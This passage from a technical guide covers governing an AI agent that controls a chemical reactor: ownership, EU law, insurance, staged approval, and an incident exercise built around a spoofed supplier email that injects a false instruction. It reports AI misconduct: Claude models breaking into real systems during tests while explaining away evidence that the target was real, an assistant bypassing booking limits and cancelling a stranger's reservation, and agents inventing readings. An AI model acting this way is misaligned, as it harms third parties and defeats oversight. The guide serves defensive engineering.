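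The plant's version of the table needs names and telephone numbers as well as job titles. Each owner also needs a deputy with the same authority, since batches run overnight and people take holidays. Deloitte suggests measuring the share of agents that have an assigned owner. A stricter test of the table is to ask the IT manager, a shift supervisor and the safety lead separately who may reconnect the agent after a fault, and check that they give the same name.

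### A disagreement over wider limits

The production manager wants to let the agent run the reactor at up to 80 °C without an operator's approval. The gateway already permits 75 to 80 °C with approval, but requests expire after 15 minutes, and busy night-shift operators often miss them. Weak raw material reacts slowly. If the reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C, as its heat does in the earlier cooling example, a batch of it that takes 6 hours at 75 °C would take about 4.2 hours at 80 °C.

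The safety lead refuses because the operators' alarm is also set at 80 °C. A control loop that holds the liquid at 80 °C will let the temperature drift a few tenths of a degree either way, so the alarm would sound repeatedly during normal production and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

Under the layer of protection analysis, losing the alarm raises the estimated frequency of a burst to one in 100,000 a year. If the company accepts at most one in 500,000 a year for this harm, that estimate would be five times the limit, and the managing director couldn't accept the proposal without first changing the limit.

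The production manager suggests moving the alarm to 84 °C, and the safety lead refuses again. A batch spoils if it stays at 85 °C, and the liquid can warm by 1 °C a minute, so the operators would have about a minute to prevent spoilage. They would also have six minutes, instead of ten, before the safety shutdown at 90 °C.

The process engineer owns the recipe range and proposes allowing 78 °C without approval, but only when the laboratory has confirmed that the material is weak. A weak batch would then take about 4.9 hours, which gives the production manager nearly two-thirds of the time saving. The setpoint would stay 2 °C below the alarm. Requiring the laboratory's confirmation also prevents a false email from producing the higher temperature by itself.

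The safety lead agrees only if the gateway reads the result directly from the laboratory's system, because the agent might misreport it. The laboratory's system can now influence the reactor, so the company has to add it to the inventory of write paths. The safety lead also asks for a count of alarms during the first ten weak batches. If the alarm still sounds in normal operation, the range goes back to 75 °C.

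The production manager's request for 80 °C was refused, but the manager knows why and what evidence could reopen the question. A veto without a stated reason would probably have led to the same argument every month. If the two managers had shared ownership of the range, the result might have depended on which one could persuade an engineer to change the gateway.

### Duties that the law fixes

In the European Union, several laws determine who is responsible for parts of this work, so a company can't assign every duty as it likes. The dates below are current as of early December 2026.

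| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Directors of companies in its scope | Approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and take training | In force through national laws |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Companies that provide or use AI | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Now |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | Mainly AI providers, with some duties for users | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
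| AI Act, safety components of certain products | Mainly AI providers | The same high-risk requirements | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Meet health and safety requirements before sale or first use | From 20 January 2027 |

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services and important industries, generally covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including energy, drinking water and chemical manufacturing. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and allows national law to hold managers liable for breaches. The adhesive company's directors could therefore let the IT manager run the agent's account, but they would have to approve the overall measures themselves. Each country writes its own version of these rules, so the company has to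 check the national law.

The AI Act's dates changed in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaces the model behind such a system in 2028 should therefore check whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

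An agent's high-risk status can depend on whether it is a "safety component". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety tasks such as optimising performance doesn't qualify, but the regulation's next paragraph includes any AI system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". A company can't avoid this classification just by calling its agent a planning tool. If the reactor's agent could set any temperature up to 120 °C, a malfunction could clearly endanger people. With the gateway in place, the company could argue that a malfunction wouldn't endanger anyone, though a regulator might disagree.

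An agent that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also falls under one of the Act's listed uses or product laws. The entry for critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it probably excludes an adhesive factory. A water utility whose agent adjusts chlorine dosing would have to check much more carefully whether the agent is high-risk.

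Most of the AI requirements for machines will come from machinery law rather than the AI Act. Under the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in one part of its list, and the July amendments moved machinery into that part. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply to machines that contain AI.

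Under the Machinery Regulation, a buyer can also take on a manufacturer's duties by modifying a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that its maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard needing extra protective devices. Connecting an agent to an older machine might meet that test. The OT engineering lead should check whether it does before making the connection, since the answer could change who has to prove that the machine is safe.

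EU workplace safety law has also required employers to protect their workers since 1989, and hiring outside experts doesn't remove that duty. The heating vendor may owe the company money after an accident, but the company is still responsible for its workers' safety.

### Damage that neither insurer covers

If a cyberattack damages a reactor, the company's property insurer and cyber insurer may both refuse to pay. Many property policies exclude damage with a digital cause. Cyber policies typically cover investigations, data restoration and income lost during a computer outage, but exclude injuries and damage to physical property.

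LMA 5400, a model clause the Lloyd's Market Association published in 2019 for property policies, is an example of the second exclusion. It excludes losses from malicious acts involving a computer system and from accidental computer errors or failures. It still covers physical damage from a fire or explosion caused by such an error or failure, but not by a malicious act. The stricter LMA 5401 omits that exception.

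With LMA 5400 in its property policy, the adhesive company might find itself in this position:

| What happens | Property policy | Typical cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| A steam valve sticks and the reactor explodes | Covers the damage | Doesn't apply |
| The agent misreads an email and the reactor explodes | Covers the damage from the explosion | Excludes the damage |
| The agent misreads an email and a batch spoils | Excludes the loss | Probably excludes the adhesive |
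| An attacker's email steers the agent and the reactor explodes | Excludes the damage | Excludes the damage, but may pay for the investigation |

Whether an explosion is insured could therefore depend on whether an email contained hidden instructions. Without the original message and the gateway's log, nobody may be able to prove whether it did. The word "explosion" can also cause a dispute, because some policies separately treat a vessel that bursts from internal pressure.

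The finance director should be responsible for this problem and consult the safety lead, who knows which accidents are plausible. Together they can send both insurers the four cases in the table and ask for written answers before the policies renew. Some insurers sell separate cover for physical damage from cyberattacks. The finance director can use the safety lead's estimates of frequency and damage to judge whether the price is reasonable, although the frequency of deliberate attacks will remain largely a guess.

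## Approving a connection and its later changes

The formal review that missed the agent's new model is called management of change, and plants carry it out before altering equipment, software or procedures. To extend it to the agent, the company has to decide what counts as a change and how much evidence each change needs.

### How plants review changes

In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires management of change for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Before any change, a company has to address the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. For the reactor agent's new model, the technical basis is that it handles suppliers' emails better. The effect on safety is unknown until someone tests whether the new model requests dangerous temperatures more often than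 the old one.

The rule exempts "replacements in kind", so a fitter can replace a worn valve without a review if the new one has the same specification. A renewed credential with the same permissions could reasonably qualify too, but a new model version shouldn't, because no specification can show that it will respond to an email as the old one did.

In guidance accompanying the rule, OSHA counts "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms as changes to equipment. It also asks for a time limit on temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent. So if an engineer gives the agent a write tool for a weekend trial, the approval should state when someone will remove the tool. For a minor, well-understood change, one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. A complex change may need a hazard study and approval from operations, maintenance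 and safety.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, recommends reviewing departures from normal operation as well as planned changes (*Management of Change*, 2001). After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, CSB asked OSHA to require reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect safety. In 2013, CSB still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable.

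### Changes that should reopen a review

An agent can start behaving differently even when nothing at the plant has changed. ASD's ACSC warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a developer who rewrites a description could change which tool an agent uses, even if the tools themselves work as before.

An AI service can get worse even when the customer hasn't changed anything. Claude's answers got worse for about a month in 2025 because of three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the problems right away, and the company identified them only after many users had complained.

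The adhesive company should reopen its review when any of these change:

- the model or its version, including any backup model that answers some requests
- the agent's instructions, or the reference documents and stored notes it uses
- a tool's code, description or permissions
- a connector's account, scope or data source
- the systems or people that act on the agent's output
- the gateway's limits, the recipe, an alarm or the reactor's equipment
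- the raw material or product
- the agent's owner, or the number or experience of the operators who supervise it

An unexplained change in the agent's behaviour should also reopen it, even if nobody can find a cause.

Requiring a full hazard study for every item on this list would be unworkable. Rewording one instruction might need only an automatic run of the standard tests and a signature from the person responsible, while adding a tool that can write to the plant needs much more than that.

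ASD's ACSC recommends keeping versions so that a company can return to one that behaved well. Each saved version has to include the model, instructions, tool descriptions and connector settings, because restoring the instructions alone may not restore the old behaviour. The company also needs a plan for when the AI provider withdraws the old model.

The company could also have the agent write a fixed program and then run that program without the agent. Anthropic describes an example in its preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the result through a camera, then wrote a script that aligns the laser the same way each time without the model. At the reactor, an agent could use past batches to propose a table of temperatures for different strengths of raw material. Once the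 process engineer had approved the table, ordinary code could apply it, and a later model change wouldn't affect the temperature. The company would lose some flexibility, but it may not need much for a decision with one input and one output.

### Six stages of approval

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on test infrastructure, next on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. The adhesive company could divide this into six stages. The numbers are illustrative.

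| Stage | Evidence to enter | Evidence to leave | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline test with old emails and dummy tools | A traced write path, with an owner for each link | The agent passes its injection tests and plans past batches correctly | The agent turns out to need a tool that nobody has reviewed |
| 2. Simulated plant | Proof that the simulator cannot reach the real plant | Safe requests during every simulated fault, including lost cooling | The simulator doesn't match the reactor's past records |
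| 3. Real controller, no live process | The gateway settings intended for the plant | The gateway refuses every forbidden request and returns to 70 °C when the agent disconnects | The controller receives a value that the gateway refused |
| 4. Observation of the live plant | An account that can read but not write | Enough normal and weak batches, with every large difference explained | An unsafe proposal |
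| 5. Limited writes, 68 to 72 °C, day shift only | Operators have practised cutting off the agent | 100 batches in which the gateway's log matches the reactor's readings | Operators override the agent twice in a week |
| 6. Wider limits, 65 to 75 °C | Good results with weak batches at the narrower limits | None, but the owner reviews the results every six months | Any change on the list, or a batch spoiled by the agent's setpoint |

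In the third stage, engineers connect a spare PLC to simulated sensor signals and leave its valve outputs disconnected. This can reveal faults that a software-only simulation misses. For instance, if the controller stores temperatures in tenths of a degree, it might read a request for 70 as 7 °C.

The company should write down the criteria before each stage begins. After months of work, the people running the trial will want it to succeed, and they can easily excuse a bad result if nobody has defined one. Some agents should never go beyond the fourth stage. If operators find an agent's suggestions useful and don't mind entering temperatures themselves, write access may add little.

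### Anthropic's test incidents

The second stage is safe only if the simulated plant is isolated from the real one. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, each model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

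| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Kept describing the environment as simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
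| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. By the end of July, it had reached two affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models behave differently from what their developers intend. It revised that view in September after a longer investigation, which found that the models had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that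 the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real situations because the newer models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic also commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

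The models in these incidents had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, so the incidents don't show that a production planning agent would attack its own plant. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, a supplier to power plants, argues in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents and similar ones at OpenAI as near misses.

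Telling an agent that a plant is simulated doesn't isolate it from the real one, and may make it less careful if the isolation fails. The network and the agent's credentials must block access to the real plant, whatever the agent has been told. Anthropic thinks the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for companies that test its models, and several would suit the reactor. The simulator's only outside connection should be to the AI model, and the key for that connection should stay outside the simulator. Before every run, an engineer should try to reach the real controller, the heating vendor's cloud and the open internet from inside the simulator, and confirm every attempt fails. The real gateway should also reject the simulator's signing key in case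 the isolation fails, as it did in July when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions that could turn out to be false. They should check that the task is possible within those limits, since agents often look for another way to complete it when it isn't. If a simulated batch needs 78 °C and the agent may request only 75 °C, testers should instruct it to report the problem and stop. The simulated reactor also needs a different name from the real one, to avoid the confusion in the Opus 4.7 case.

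### Six weeks of observation

In the fourth stage, the agent receives live data and proposes a setpoint for each batch, but its proposals go only to a log. The operators shouldn't see them, because a suggested temperature could influence the operators' own choice, which the company wants to compare with the agent's. If the reactor runs ten batches a week, six weeks produce 60 comparisons.

| Agent's proposal compared with the operators' setpoint | Batches | What the process engineer found |
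|---|---|---|
| Within 1 °C | 52 | No important difference |
| 2 to 3 °C higher | 4 | The raw material was weak, and both choices were acceptable |
| 4 °C lower | 1 | Operators had left the previous batch's 74 °C in place, so the agent was right |
| 5 °C lower | 1 | Operators had seen that the mixture was unusually thick, but the agent had no data on this |
| 7 °C higher | 2 | The agent had used a strength figure for a different product |

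If positive and negative differences in the first row are allowed to cancel out, the agent's proposals were on average only 0.25 °C above the operators' setpoints. That average hides two proposals of 77 °C for normal batches that should have run at 70 °C. The engineer therefore has to examine every large difference, preferably without knowing which temperature came from the agent, because an engineer who knows may assume that the operators were right.

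Operators notice things that sensors don't record, such as the thick mixture. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had a similar problem when testing the Model Hardware Standard. They had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in the samples was causing errors it had treated as software bugs.

The 52 close matches are also less convincing than they look. Only nine of the 60 batches used weak raw material, and operators normally run the others at the recipe's 70 °C. A program that always proposed 70 °C would have matched the operators on nearly all of the other 51. Even if the agent handled all nine weak-material batches correctly, its true error rate on such batches could be as high as 28%, using the same 95% bound as in the injection tests. The company should therefore decide in advance how many weak-material batches it needs to see, rather than how many weeks to wait.

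Rare errors are even harder to measure. The accident estimate assumed that the agent would request a setpoint above 110 °C once a year. It made no such request in these 60 batches, but the 95% upper bound is about 4.9% per batch, or 24 requests a year at 500 batches a year. At that rate, the likelihood of a burst reactor would be 24 times the company's estimate and 12 times the limit it accepted. To support the once-a-year figure by observation alone, the company would need about 1,500 batches without such a request, which would take three years. Any change to the model during that time would restart the count.

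The trial may also be too short to include a plant fault. If the cooling-water pump fails once every two years on average, there is only about a 6% chance of a failure in six weeks, so the trial would probably end without any evidence of what the agent does when cooling is lost. Safety+Health reports on a batch reactor that exploded at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. Investigators found that a vent valve may not have opened when the control system commanded it to. Weeks of normal batches would not show how an agent would respond to such a fault, so engineers have to create it in the simulator many times. Those tests depend on someone having thought of the fault and modelled it correctly.

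Observation can't show how the agent responds to its own mistakes either. The operators keep the reactor near 70 °C, so a bad proposal has no effect on the temperatures the agent reads next. The drift in Rosenthal's simulation, where the agent came to treat an altered state as its target, might not appear until the agent has write access.

After the trial, the company could fix the cause of the two wrong proposals by making the agent check the product code. That changes the agent, so the new version has to pass the earlier tests again and start a new observation period.

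### The first writes

When the company gives the agent write access, it should begin with changes that somebody can undo, because the agent may bypass a system's limits. In a small case from Australia in August 2026, a man asked an AI assistant, which used a Claude model through the agent platform OpenClaw, to book a gym class. According to AUSCERT (2026), the assistant found a way around the booking system's limits and reserved places weeks earlier than the system was supposed to allow.

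The man was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top (Schneier, *AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026). The assistant tested the idea by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved the man up to third. The booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026). The assistant then couldn't restore the other person's place.

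The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The user had asked a question, and the agent answered it by trying the action on a real person's booking. Similarly, a planner who asks the reactor's agent "Could we finish this batch sooner?" might want only an estimate, but the agent might raise the reactor's temperature.

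Before the fifth stage, the company should list each action the agent can take, whether it can be undone, who can undo it and how quickly. Operators can return a setpoint to 70 °C, but they can't recover a batch that has spoiled. A cancelled delivery may be impossible to reinstate if the supplier sells the material to someone else. The agent shouldn't be able to take irreversible actions without approval, and it needs a way to answer hypothetical questions without using its write tools.

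Widening the agent's limits requires evidence from the conditions in which it will use them. A hundred normal batches between 68 and 72 °C don't show that it can choose the right temperature between 72 and 75 °C for weak material. The company could widen the range one degree at a time and require a set number of batches of weak material at each step.

If production planning later wants a different model, the new version starts again at the first stage. The company can reuse the simulator and the test messages, so the early stages may take days instead of months. Meanwhile, the approved version keeps running. If the AI provider has withdrawn that version's model, the operators go back to entering temperatures from the signed recipe.

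## Detecting and handling an incident across the three teams

Suppose that, despite these reviews, OT engineering reopens the heating vendor's connection to the reactor for an afternoon of tuning and nobody closes it afterwards. That night, an email from a supplier's stolen account falsely reports weak raw material, and the agent enters 79 °C in the production plan. The gateway requires an operator's approval, and nobody gives it before the request expires. But the workflow platform copies every plan to the vendor's cloud, and at 02:10 the vendor's software loads 79 °C into the reactor's controller.

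### What each record contains

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | 01:53: read the email and called the tool that edits the plan | Whether anything happened at the reactor |
| IT log | 01:53: the agent's account edited a plan | The reason for the edit |
| Gateway's log | 01:54: received a request for 79 °C; 02:08: request expired | The route through the vendor's cloud |
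| OT monitor, which records commands on the plant network | 02:10: the vendor's connection wrote 79 °C to the setpoint | The email, the agent and the plan |
| Historian | From 02:11: the liquid gets warmer | Who or what changed the setpoint |
| Safety instrumented system's log | Nothing, because the liquid is below 90 °C | Everything that happens below its limit |

An engineer who reads only the gateway's log would conclude that the safeguard had worked. Somebody has to match that log with the other records to find out what actually happened.

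A shared request number makes this much easier. When the agent starts a task, the software around it creates the number and stores it with the email's identifier. Each later system copies the number into its log. The language model shouldn't create or report the number, since agents have invented confirmation readings in tests on a real plant.

The request number won't reach the equipment. The vendor's software may drop it, and a command in a simple industrial protocol such as Modbus has room for an address and a value but not for a request number. To trace that last step, the investigator has to match the value and the time, which requires accurate clocks. If the OT monitor's clock had not been moved forward for summer time, it would record the write at 01:10, 43 minutes before the agent edited the plan. The investigator might then rule out the agent and blame the vendor. All the systems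 should take their time from the same source, with a backup inside the plant in case the office network is down. Anyone collecting evidence should record how far off each clock is before correcting it.

Some steps leave no record to match. If the agent emails "try 74 °C" to an operator who types it in, the OT monitor shows an ordinary entry from the operator's screen. The company could ask operators to enter the request number with each change, though people forget. A work order has its own number, but when a fitter installs the wrong valve, no command crosses the network. The historian may show only that the reactor heats more slowly afterward. If the agent fails to order an urgent repair, the logs may contain no trace of the failure.

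ASD's ACSC warns that an agent's tools may work outside what its monitoring covers, and that logs can become so long and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them. Its guidance recommends keeping a single audit log of everything agents send each other and giving no agent write access to logs. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

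### How many plants could see this

Few plants could produce all six records. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring, doesn't explain the estimate, and has published other figures that are hard to reconcile with it. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), the web page for its annual report, gives the share of OT networks with "visibility" as 30%. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), the report's launch announcement, states that 46% of the company's assessments found adequate monitoring, but a chart in the briefing slides, Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026), gives 46% as the share with visibility gaps. The assessments cover only companies that hired Dragos, and even on the most favourable reading, almost half of those companies had gaps.

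People often notice a problem before any software does. In 30% of the cases Dragos responded to in 2025, the investigation began because someone noticed that "something seemed wrong" in operations. Some of those cases may have been ordinary faults, so 30% is not the share of attacks discovered this way. In many of the cases, nobody had collected the data needed to tell a fault from an attack. That data can't be recovered later because, as Dragos points out, commands disappear from the network once a system has sent them.

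The launch announcement also reports that 82% of organisations lacked clear criteria for when an unusual event in the process should trigger a cyber investigation. The briefing slides list four possible explanations: an attack, an equipment failure, an AI error or an authorised change. The 79 °C setpoint involves three of them, because an attacker sent the email, the agent treated it as genuine, and the company had authorised the vendor's connection.

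Better monitoring probably speeds up the response. Organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry, according to Dragos (2026). But the press release also describes the 42 days as the average time ransomware stayed in OT environments, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Companies with good monitoring probably also have better staff and backups, which may explain part of the difference.

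About half of the incidents in the 2025 SANS survey were detected within 24 hours (Dragos, 2025). Such times are far too long for the reactor, which can warm from 70 to 90 °C in 20 minutes. Only 18% of respondents to the 2026 survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack (Help Net Security).

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from five US agencies, describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools to explore Siemens PLCs and prepare for later disruption. It recommends looking for writes outside planned change periods and configuration changes without a work order. It also lists activity at odd hours and patterns that look automated, but these are weak signs at the reactor, where the gateway writes automatically day and night.

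The adhesive company could use a simpler test. Every setpoint change should match either a request the gateway accepted or an operator's entry. If a change matches neither, an alert should appear in the control room within a minute, and the operators should call IT even if the temperature looks normal.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Attackers can also use AI of their own. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). That article counts nine government agencies, whereas Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts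 11 organisations and a water utility.

Gambit asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running a platform that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. The attacker showed no real knowledge of OT and hadn't asked Claude to look for it, but Claude recognised the platform's importance and recommended it as a target.

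The platform's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated attempts. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker accessed any control system or could see what the plant was doing, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

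The techniques were already public, but Dragos was worried that Claude took only hours to identify the route towards OT, and that an attacker with no interest in OT ended up trying to enter it. Many more attackers know office networks than industrial ones. Dragos added that it had not seen AI attack OT autonomously. It made that assessment before Booz Allen's supervised laboratory tests, in which a model reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

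The Monterrey case is sometimes a poor guide to what would happen if someone misused a company's own agent:

| | Attacker's own AI, as in Monterrey | The adhesive company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | None, so it has to break in | A valid account and an approved route |
| Likely traces | Network scans, failed logins, unfamiliar programs | An ordinary edit with an unusual value |
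| Who might notice first | IT security staff | An operator or planner |
| How to stop it | Remove the intruder from the network | Cut off the agent, then find out who steered it |

A strong password stopped the Monterrey attacker at the platform, but it would not protect against the supplier's email, because the agent is already logged in.

### The order of the response

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend that plants add AI failures to their incident plans, but they don't set out an order of steps. The following order makes sense for the reactor because the liquid can become dangerous before an investigator can find the cause. If the liquid is already close to a dangerous temperature, the shift supervisor should skip to the emergency stop.

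1. **Stop new writes.** Block every outside route to the setpoint, including the vendor's. Otherwise, a new command can undo whatever the operators do next.
2. **Move to the fallback state.** Blocking writes leaves the last value, 79 °C, in the controller. An operator should enter 70 °C by hand, because the gateway changes the setpoint by only 0.2 °C a minute and would need 45 minutes.
3. **Confirm the process with independent instruments.** An intruder may have altered the screen, so someone should read the separate thermometer and the gauge on the cooling-water pipe. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and even their own senses.
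4. **Revoke access.** Disable the agent's account, the vendor's account and any tokens either could have exposed.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the logs, the original email, the agent's saved memory and the model version before anyone restarts or rebuilds a system.
6. **Restart with approval from operations and safety.** Both need to know how the value reached the controller, since the same route may still be open.

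Revoking access only at step 4 gives an intruder several more minutes of access, which they might use elsewhere. If IT staff are available, they can prepare the revocation during the first three steps and carry it out as soon as the operators confirm that the reactor is under control. They can also copy logs that might soon be overwritten. The delay should be short. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that intruders often keep their access to OT because removing it requires coordination with operations.

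### When containment disturbs production

Disabling an agent's account first can leave a harmful command running. Suppose an operator has approved a 65-minute rise from 65 to 78 °C, and IT disables the agent's account after ten minutes. The gateway checked the agent's signature when the request arrived and doesn't check it again. It is supposed to stop if it loses contact with the agent, but because it only collects requests from a queue, it may not register a disabled office account as lost contact. The setpoint could keep rising for another 55 minutes. Letting the IT manager disable the account at any hour is safe only if engineers have confirmed by testing that this also stops the gateway.

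If all the company's workflows still share one account at the vendor, disabling that account also stops the messages that schedule maintenance.

Many companies have security software that automatically disconnects a computer when it detects suspicious activity. This works well for an office laptop, but if the software disconnected the gateway's computer, the gateway could no longer return the setpoint to 70 °C, and the next batch would start at whatever temperature the last one had reached. A timer in the PLC can prevent this. The gateway sends the PLC a signal every minute, and if five in a row are missing, the PLC gradually returns the setpoint to 70 °C.

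Disconnecting a supporting system can be just as disruptive. According to SANS Institute, in many of the worst incidents of 2025, attackers cut off operators' view of the process by attacking login systems and virtualization servers, without touching a PLC. A defender who shuts down the same servers would cause the same loss. Dragos' *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026), which promotes the company's own monitoring product, argues that IT security tools can't interpret OT protocols. A tool with that limitation can't show whether a disconnection is safe for the reactor.

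ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible for the reactor's agent but would be a bad rule for the SCADA server.

### A timed exercise

The company can practise with the 79 °C incident. The batch in the vessel is normal, at 70 °C. A facilitator reads out each development at the stated minute, and the participants say what they would do without touching the real controls. They don't know that the vendor's connection is open, or that the vendor's software reloads the plan every five minutes.

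| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | Who decides | A good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The setpoint changes to 79 °C, with no alarm | Nobody knows yet | None |
| 2 | An operator notices; the liquid is at 71 °C | Operator | Check the gateway's display, find no accepted request and call the shift supervisor |
| 3 | Nobody in the control room made the change | Shift supervisor | Cut off the agent and have the operator enter 70 °C |
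| 5 | The setpoint goes back to 79 °C; the liquid is at 73 °C | Shift supervisor | Block all outside writes and have the operator enter 70 °C again |
| 8 | The screen shows 75 °C | Operator | Compare it with the separate thermometer and check the cooling water |
| 10 | IT's security software recommends disconnecting the SCADA server | IT manager, with the shift supervisor's agreement | Keep it connected until the batch is stable, and block its office connections |
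| 15 | The setpoint has stayed at 70 °C and the liquid is cooling | IT manager | Disable the agent's and vendor's accounts |
| 25 | The vendor offers to log in and check its settings | OT engineering lead | Refuse, and ask the vendor to save its logs |
| 40 | The liquid is back at 70 °C | Process engineer | Hold the batch for a quality test |
| 60 | The production manager wants the agent back for the morning plan | OT engineering lead, after consulting the safety lead | Keep it disconnected and have planners do the work |

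The turning point is minute 5, when the supervisor has followed the procedure for a faulty agent and it hasn't worked because the value is coming from somewhere else. If the team spends the next ten minutes looking for a fault in the agent, the reactor will reach 79 °C. The 80 °C alarm might not go off, since the control loop could settle just below that temperature.

Minute 5 also exposes a gap in the responsibility table. The shift supervisor may cut off the agent, but the maintenance manager is responsible for changes by the vendor and is asleep at 02:15. The exercise should lead the company to settle several points in advance:

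- The shift supervisor may block any outside connection that can write to the reactor, without calling anyone first.
- One switch in the control room does this, and engineers have tested what else it stops.
- IT's security software may alert staff about the SCADA server, the gateway and the operators' login system, but may not disconnect them automatically.
- The operators know how long they can run the reactor without SCADA, and which instruments to read.
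- The vendor keeps its logs for a fixed period and has a telephone number that someone answers at night.
- One person writes down each decision and its time, and knows which authorities to inform.

Even if the agent is working, reopening the vendor's connection would again let the agent's plan reach the setpoint without passing through the gateway. The safety lead can therefore veto the reconnection under the rule that limits which tags the agent may write. Before reconnecting, the company should stop sending temperatures to the vendor's cloud or make the vendor's software ignore them.

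Operators and fitters should take part in the exercise alongside managers, because an operator makes the first useful observation in it. Organisations that include field technicians and operators in such exercises report readiness levels 1.7 times as high as those that don't, according to the SANS Institute. These are self-ratings, and companies that include operators may also prepare better in other ways.

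In a second run, the facilitator could keep the control room's screen at 70 °C while the separate thermometer rises. Nobody would have a reason to act at minute 2, and the company would learn how often anyone reads that thermometer.
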